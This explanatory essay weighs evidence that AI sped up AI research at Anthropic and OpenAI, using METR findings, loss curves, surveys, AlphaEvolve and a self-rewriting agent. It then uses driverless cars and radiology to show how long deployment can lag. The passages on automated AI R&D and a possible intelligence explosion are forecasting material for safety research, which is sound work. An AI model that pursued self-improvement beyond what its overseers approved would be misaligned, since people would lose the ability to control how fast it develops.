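Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Some well-informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, so they probably didn't reach this conclusion just because they expected it.

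The scores of public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Newer, unreleased internal models scored too high to fit that pattern. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

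Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic argued that the information could help other developers go faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable.

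In interviews that Brinsa describes, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. They described early signs that AI could do important parts of model training without help, but METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own.

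The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that a change in training methods might explain much of the acceleration instead. OpenAI's pace on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit from reasoning training a year later.

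This would help explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes all developers, since the earlier period then contains OpenAI's speed-up. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. However, METR saw the redacted evidence and still thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October. Outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind this conclusion, so how much weight they give it depends on how far they trust METR's judgement.

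### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift at Anthropic rests on the following assumptions:

1. AI is responsible for the whole doubling of progress.
2. Training compute keeps growing as before, so software has to improve two to three times as fast.
3. Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and AI increases only labour, which must rise four- to ninefold.
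4. Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas, which raises the uplift to about ten.

The first assumption matters a great deal, because METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and the acceleration itself could be well below or above a factor of two. The table shows the labour uplift before step 4, assuming software supplied half of earlier progress.

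| Total acceleration | Progress multiplier from AI alone | Software speed-up | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 10 |

For example, if progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old pace. AI therefore multiplied progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This lowers the labour uplift from nine to just under six. If the 1.4-fold figure for all developers is more accurate, the uplift is less than three.

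The growth equation gives a rough estimate of the size of step 4. Suppose software used to improve threefold a year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. After about five months, it is one doubling ahead of where the old pace would have taken it. If β, the exponent for rising difficulty, is 0.3, further progress is then 1.23 times as hard. Doubling labour raises output only by a factor of √2, so labour has to rise by a factor of 1.23², or about 1.5, to compensate. This raises the required uplift from 6.25 to about 9.5, which is close to Cotra's figure. If β were 0.75, the required uplift would be about 18.

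A tenfold uplift is also a larger speedup than a lab would get from hiring nine assistants for every researcher. Cotra compares it to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, which agrees well with her estimate. But Brinsa explains that this figure is the average from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. The agreement therefore doesn't make either number much more reliable.

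Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She reasons that better AI should speed up researchers further, which should produce better AI sooner. METR's estimate covers a period when this compounding may have begun, but a doubled pace alone doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

### What this implies about an intelligence explosion

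In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that automation will come sooner than he expected, and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

To answer the second question, he divides the feedback loop into stages:

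- **More capable AI supplies more research labour.** Here Davidson changed his mind the most. Anthropic's models gained only about two years' worth of progress on the capability index, and he hadn't expected such a gain to produce so much extra labour.
- **More labour increases total research effort.** The evidence counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It doesn't count against the view Davidson finds more plausible, that a fixed supply of chips would eventually cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
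- **More research effort produces more capable AI.** If some of the acceleration came from something other than AI, research may have been more productive than he thought. This is a small change if AI caused most of the acceleration.

The first and third of these are partly alternative explanations of the same data. Suppose AI only doubled Anthropic's research labour. With equal weights for labour and experiment compute, software would then improve √2, or 1.4, times as fast. If software improved 2.4 times as fast, the remaining factor of 1.7 must have come from research becoming more productive, or from Anthropic increasing other inputs, such as staff and experiment compute, faster than before. Davidson therefore argues that anyone who accepts the acceleration but doubts AI's role should usually become more optimistic about the returns to research.

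METR hasn't directly measured how much labour AI supplies. Cotra and Davidson infer it from the speed of progress, using assumptions about how labour and compute combine. If experiment compute is harder to replace with labour than the equal-weight formula implies, AI must have supplied even more labour to produce the same acceleration, but further increases in labour would speed up progress less.

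METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the following 12 months, which Davidson counts as slight evidence that a shortage of computing power won't soon stop the acceleration. But METR wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Anthropic's training compute also kept growing throughout, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen if training compute stopped growing. If many of the best new algorithms help only at larger scales, progress with a fixed supply of chips could be much slower. Davidson concludes that the loop might or might not lead to an explosion, and he is less convinced that it will than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

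### OpenAI's prediction loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the prediction loss of 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5. It tested each model before reinforcement learning, using the same held-out sample of its own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. They left one unreleased model out of the calculation. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

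overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate, but less than six months at the new one.

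Reasoning training can't explain this break, because the loss is measured before that stage. The OpenAI data are therefore some evidence of faster research, and nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's scores doesn't account for them.

But the loss record is weaker evidence that AI caused an acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but OpenAI may simply have trained larger models. gw attributes the break to two years of delayed research arriving at once, and adds that the first model after the break came about five or six months before GPT-6.2. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up more than once if the runs overlapped. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power.

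The measurement also has problems. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so without a correction some later models would look worse than they were. This could make the flat period look flatter, but it wouldn't explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed the method again.

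The factor of seven depends heavily on that flat period. If the loss had fallen by 0.04 a year before 2026 instead of 0.022, the new rate would be only four times as fast. The factor of seven also can't be compared with Anthropic's factor of two, because nobody knows how a given reduction in loss translates into points on a capability index.

### Code output, surveys and trials

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

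Kwa estimates that research has sped up by a factor of about 1.8, based on the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor and the assumption that extra code partly substitutes for other work. A comment on his post describes the opposite case, in which every project needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, and the two used to take equal shares of a researcher's time. Even if coding became instantaneous, researchers could then complete only twice as many projects. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that each project uses much more code or that code is replacing other work. For instance, a researcher might test ten ideas instead of working out in advance which is most promising.

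The extra tests may not lead to more discoveries. Another commenter describes testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Code review can also use up much of the time saved on programming. If AI cuts programming from four hours to one but increases review from one hour to three, a five-hour job still takes four hours. The amount of merged code rises in both cases, so it is a poor measure of research progress by itself.

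Staff surveys are meant to measure the value of the work directly. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain at 4x on average, and by October the Slack polls put it at 12x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the first figure and asks Anthropic to define it more precisely. It also suggests that an independent group survey employees, managers and company leaders.

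Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had relied partly on an earlier survey of this kind to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the argument inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

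METR's own trials show why it distrusts self-reports. In 2025 it randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff make the same proportional error, their reported gains of 4x and 12x would be about 2.7x and 8x. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, but the gains would still be large after correcting for one of that size.

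Newer results that METR reported in February 2026 no longer show the slowdown. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the speedup, because some developers wouldn't take part, or wouldn't submit certain tasks, if they might have to work without AI. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find developers willing to work without it for comparison.

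Trials like these also don't measure progress at Anthropic. A researcher comparing training methods might benefit greatly from a hundred agents running experiments overnight, but a developer fixing a known bug in open-source software has little use for them.

### AI systems that improved AI

Gemini models have helped speed up the training of their successors through AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind described in 2025. The models propose changes to computer programs, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the software used to train Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

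The gain was small. A company would need about 70 separate savings of 1% to cut its training time in half. The faster software accounted for only a small part of the training process, so training as a whole sped up much less than the software did. But Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve reduced the engineering time for this kind of work from weeks to days, so finding 70 such savings may be much more feasible than it used to be.

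Also in 2025, Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia reported a larger gain from a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine. It repeatedly rewrote the code of a programming agent, including the agent's tools and its way of working, and kept versions that did well on tests. The agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The improvement was recursive because a better programming agent was also better at rewriting itself. But the underlying language model never changed, so this is the kind of loop that Ord expects to run out of improvements quickly.

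Both systems worked on problems where a computer could score the result. Their results are good evidence that AI can improve parts of AI development, but they don't show that it can choose which research is worth doing.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed rules on dangerous capabilities, formally defines dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

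In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

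*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic warned in the documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company already had. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on the effects it had observed from current ones.

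The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough, so the announcement doesn't independently confirm that AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace. But it shows that the company expected acceleration strongly enough to tell investors, who could sue if the statement was misleading.

### A one-off speed-up or a compounding one

If AI doubles the pace of research once and the new pace then holds, each year brings as much progress as two years did before. A compounding speed-up would keep raising the pace, though the two could look the same at first.

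The table shows the gain on Anthropic's capability index from late 2026 under three assumptions, starting from METR's trend of about 29 points a year.

| Time from the start | Old pace returns | New pace holds | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 points | 15 points | 17 points |
| 12 months | 15 | 29 | 42 |
| 24 months | 30 | 58 | 126 |

Six months of scores should be enough to notice a return to the old pace, but probably not to detect compounding. A pace that doubles every year would put models less than three points above a steady trend after six months, and about 13 points above it after a year. dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what seem to be versions of the same model in METR's data, so a three-point difference at six months could depend on which version a company tested.

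AI's contribution to AI research could be growing even if the pace of progress is steady, because the research may be getting harder at a rate that offsets the extra help. If AI's contribution had stopped growing while the research kept getting harder, progress should gradually slow.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need data on inputs as well as scores. The most useful would be Anthropic's headcount, experiment compute and AI labour over time, and how much each new algorithm improves results at the same training compute. If efficiency gains kept accelerating while headcount and compute grew at their old rates, that would be good evidence of compounding. If the improvement instead followed a burst of hiring or a single new training method, that would suggest a one-off gain.

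Comparing companies would also help. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after its speed-up in 2024. If AI is accelerating research in general, OpenAI should see a second acceleration on the ordinary capability index, since it also uses powerful models internally. OpenAI's loss may already show one, but if gw's explanation is right, the loss will return to a slower decline. Another year of models would test these predictions.

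Some of the missing data already exist. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model but had to leave them out of its public report.

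## How long driverless cars took from demonstration to service

Benchmark scores and prediction loss measure how an AI system performs in tests, but it can take much longer for a system to do a job dependably outside them. People who expect a long deployment lag usually cite driverless cars. A computer steered a minivan almost all the way across the United States in 1995, but the public couldn't hail a driverless car until 2020.

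### From steering to driving

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan fitted with a camera and a computer. The van steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, according to a team member's account in The Robot Report. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, although Roos's history of the field calls that part of the trip fully autonomous.

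The figure of 98.2% also makes the van sound closer to a human driver than it was. The researchers steered for 52 miles, or one mile in every 55. Even if only one in a hundred of those miles would have ended in a crash without their help, the van would have crashed about once every 5,500 miles. That is about 100 times the rate for American drivers, who have about one police-reported crash every 530,000 miles.

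DARPA, the US military's research agency, then organized races for cars with nobody on board. The table shows the main steps from the 1995 trip to a service open to the public.

| Date | Event | Distance | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | Navlab 5 crosses the country | 2,849 miles | Researchers worked the pedals and steered for 1.8% of the way |
| March 2004 | First DARPA race, in the Mojave Desert | 142-mile course, of which the best car covered 7.3 | Nobody on board |
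| October 2005 | Second DARPA race, also in the desert | 132 miles, which five of 23 cars finished | Nobody on board |
| November 2007 | DARPA Urban Challenge, on the streets of a closed military base | About 60 miles, which six of 11 cars finished | Nobody on board |
| 2009–2015 | Google tests cars on public roads | About 1.3 million miles | Trained operators ready to take over |
| October 2015 | Google sends a blind passenger through Austin alone | One short trip | Nobody at the controls |
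| October 2020 | Waymo, Google's former project, opens its driverless service to the public in Phoenix | A regular taxi service | Nobody at the controls, with remote staff to advise the car |

In the 19 months between the first two races, the farthest any car drove rose from 7.3 miles to the full 132-mile course. But DARPA had closed the desert courses to other traffic. The 2007 cars had to obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles, though not with pedestrians or cyclists.

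Steve Mahan, the passenger in the 2015 ride, sat in a car with no steering wheel or pedals, so the ride demonstrated driving without human help. But it was a single trip on a route the company had chosen. Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel. Almost two years later, it opened a driverless service to the public.

### What company leaders predicted

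Leaders of the companies building these cars usually expected them much sooner.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected families in Phoenix got rides in 2017, with an employee behind the wheel |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016: a driverless car for ride-hailing services, in high volume, by 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without launching one |
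| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | In 2021, people still drove almost all of them |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides came in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |
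| Elon Musk, 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | About 20 cars were running without monitors in June 2026 |

Brin's forecast was right if rides with an employee at the wheel count, and about three years too early if they don't. The other forecasts are less open to interpretation because they named a number of cars or a type of service.

The table overstates how wrong the field was, because people remember the forecasts that failed. Pomerleau recalled in an article for Carnegie Mellon University that in 1995 his team expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or by 2015 at the latest, which was five years before Waymo opened its service to the public. In 2015 he correctly predicted that commercial vehicles were "probably five or 10 years" away. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said in 2018 that driverless cars would take decades to become widespread.

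The company leaders also had reasons to sound optimistic in public, because they needed to attract investors and engineers. Their forecasts are therefore better evidence that relying on developers' timelines is risky than of what well-informed people believed at the time.

### Rare situations

A car that drives well on an ordinary day still has to handle a great many rare situations, such as flooded roads, traffic lights that have gone out and police officers directing traffic by hand.

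If a situation comes up once in a million miles, a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 77 years, and Google's test cars would have met it once or twice in their first six years. But if there are a thousand such situations, a car meets one of them every thousand miles on average. Engineers therefore can't collect several examples of each and fix the car's responses one at a time before launching a service, so the car has to respond sensibly to situations nobody has prepared it for.

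People handle unfamiliar situations partly by understanding what they see. A driver who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones can still work out that people are repairing the road. Waymo's cars had trouble with this in 2026. In May, several drove into construction zones on freeways. In June, Waymo recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past signs closing a ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On November 5, three more entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. By then, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and the company had already tried to correct the problem.

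A rare event can also affect a whole fleet at once, because cars running the same software can all freeze in the same way. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars blocked intersections.

Waymo's remote staff give its cars information about unusual situations, while the cars keep doing the driving. This let the company start a service before its software could interpret everything by itself. It also means that a car with no driver inside may still have human help.

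### The cost of an error

Developers learn from failures, but on a public road a failure can kill someone. In 2017 testimony to Congress, published as *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Nidhi Kalra of the research organization RAND compared driverless cars to teenage drivers, because both need experience on real roads to become safe and put other people at risk while they get it.

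A single crash can also end a company's programme. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber suspended its tests on public roads for months and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

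California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld information about the crash, including video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

The technical failure was serious, but Cruise might have recovered from the crash if regulators had trusted its account of it. Still, one bad manoeuvre led to Cruise losing permission to operate, whereas a company that makes an office assistant can usually correct a bad answer and continue.

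### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

Developers could reduce the risk by proving that a car is safe before putting it into service. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving this would take.

American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The probability of a death in any one mile was therefore about 1.09 × 10^−8. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. To be 95% confident that it is no worse than people, n has to be large enough that a fleet exactly as dangerous as people would have had only a 5% chance of getting that far:

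(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 3.0/(1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive this distance. Google had 55 cars at the time.

Even this is a best case, because it assumes no deaths. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would still have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. One death would raise the distance needed for the same confidence to about 435 million miles.

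Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for injuries and crashes, which are much more common and so take fewer miles to measure. They also worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to answer harder questions.

| What the fleet has to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is no worse than people, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
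| Its true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety" concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went into service. Its figure of 275 million miles doesn't show that developers need to drive that far to build a safe car, or that regulators must require it. Simulations, closed courses and comparisons of less serious crashes all give some evidence earlier. But a simulation contains only the situations its designers thought to include, so its evidence is weakest for rare situations.

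Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, very close to the figure in the first row. But the calculation no longer applies directly, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In one of these crashes, in January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

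A company can gather this evidence quickly only after it has a large service. Waymo's current fleet of 4,488 cars would cover 275 million miles in less than four months at the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed. But Waymo had to begin with weaker evidence, expand slowly and check the results as the miles accumulated. It also combines the miles from all its software versions, so the total doesn't prove that the latest version is as safe as the earlier ones.

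### Regulation

Kalra told Congress that there was also no agreement on how safe a driverless car had to be. Some people would accept only a car that almost never crashes. Others would allow one that is slightly safer than an average driver, or even slightly less safe if early use would make it improve faster. Statistics can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much risk people will accept from a machine.

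In the United States, states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and federal rules cover the design of the vehicles. In 2017 a manufacturer could get an exemption for no more than 2,500 cars a year if its design broke those rules, for example by leaving out the steering wheel. California requires one permit to run driverless cars and another to charge passengers. Waymo began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 but couldn't charge the public for them until August 2023.

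Regulation caused some of the delay but can't explain most of it. Arizona welcomed driverless cars from 2015 and required very little paperwork, yet Waymo took until 2020 to open its service in Phoenix and five more years to build a large one there and elsewhere. Texas also had light rules, and no company ran a driverless taxi service open to everyone there before 2025. If permits had been the main obstacle, these states should have had large services years before California did.

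### One city at a time

After opening in Phoenix, Waymo expanded its driverless service to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's research summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo was in 15 cities by November 2026. Before opening in a new city, the company runs trials on closed courses and then tests in stages on public roads.

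Part of the work of expanding to a new city is technical, because Waymo makes detailed maps of each area and cities differ in their weather, road layouts and driving habits. Waymo estimates that, in the areas where it operates, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A good record in one city is therefore only partial evidence of how the cars will perform in another.

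The rest is like opening a branch of any transport business. The company needs depots, chargers, cleaners and mechanics, and people to collect cars that get stuck. Cheap cars bring little advantage if these operating costs stay high, according to Wang Haojun, chief financial officer of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, in the Chinese news report *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026). He also says that a larger fleet spends less time driving empty and shortens passengers' waits, so a new service is least efficient when it starts.

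The long delay came before Waymo's service worked well enough in its first cities to be copied elsewhere, and expansion was much faster after that. The Insurance Institute counted about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The total reached 271.3 million by June 2026, so Waymo drove roughly four-fifths of those miles in the last 18 months.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In the company's own analysis through June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The rate was 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which comes to 841 fewer crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries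 or deaths, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

The comparison adjusts for some parts of a city being more dangerous than others. It also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. The benefit varies by city and type of crash. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. It had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections that injured someone, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions.

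These figures come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them. Its researchers used the same methods in a peer-reviewed paper covering the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo also publishes the data, so others can repeat the analysis.

The best independent check is by the Insurance Institute, a safety organization funded by car insurers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger reviewed the crash reports that companies had sent to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and kept only crashes serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have told the police. Waymo had 64 of these in driverless operation, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than theirs.

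The two injury figures, 82% and 81%, agree closely, even though the researchers chose different ways to make the human and driverless data comparable. In the independent study, Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study depends on Waymo for the number of miles driven, which companies don't have to report. Other companies had not supplied theirs, so the researchers couldn't calculate their crash rates.

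An average driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer insurance claims for injuries. Old cars therefore don't explain the difference, but some of the human drivers were still drunk or tired.

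This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where the cars operate. Waymo's 82% comparison excludes freeways, where the company says it has driven too little for a statistical result. The comparison also provides almost no evidence about driving in snow.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into active road work zones. The department also cited a car that appeared to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

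Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides in every market, including those that California's order doesn't cover. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt of the year. Waymo had offered freeway rides only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on city streets continued.

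Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. One of the recalls still had no fix on November 30 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Such a recall usually means a software update, so it doesn't necessarily take cars off the road.

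The ban is consistent with the crash record, because a fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still make a kind of mistake that people rarely make. Construction workers on a closed freeway rely on cars staying out, and a low average crash rate doesn't protect them if the cars fail to recognize the closure.

### Tesla's service

Tesla used cameras instead of the more expensive laser sensors on Waymo's cars, and relied on less detailed maps. It hoped this would let it expand much faster. Tesla began taking passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began offering the public rides without one in January 2026.

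In June 2026, Tesla's unsupervised service covered the whole Austin area but used only about 20 cars. Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas, compared with Waymo's 577. Musk had said that Tesla was waiting for a better version of its software before adding many more. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the Austin cars had 17 known crashes while monitors were on board. Two of the crashes caused minor injuries. Comparing the crash rate with Waymo's would require the number of miles the Austin cars drove.

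The service then grew faster. Tesla announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles by September 3, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In November it started service in Fort Worth, the seventh city where its robotaxis run without safety monitors (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*).

One million miles is less than Waymo drives in a week, and about a quarter of the 3.9 million injury-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires to show that a fleet injures no more people than human drivers do. Tesla may be able to expand faster than Waymo did, because others have already shown regulators and passengers that a driverless service can work. But even with enormous resources and millions of cars on the road, Tesla had only just reached a small service six years after Waymo's public launch.

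### Medical imaging

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar forecast about radiology. He told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would read images better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and don't have enough of them. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about analysing images and was wrong about the timing. A radiologist also decides which scans a patient needs, discusses results with other doctors and performs some procedures, so software that reads images well does only part of the job.

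His narrower claim now has good support in at least one field. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in The Lancet on a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women having breast-cancer screening. AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but this could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

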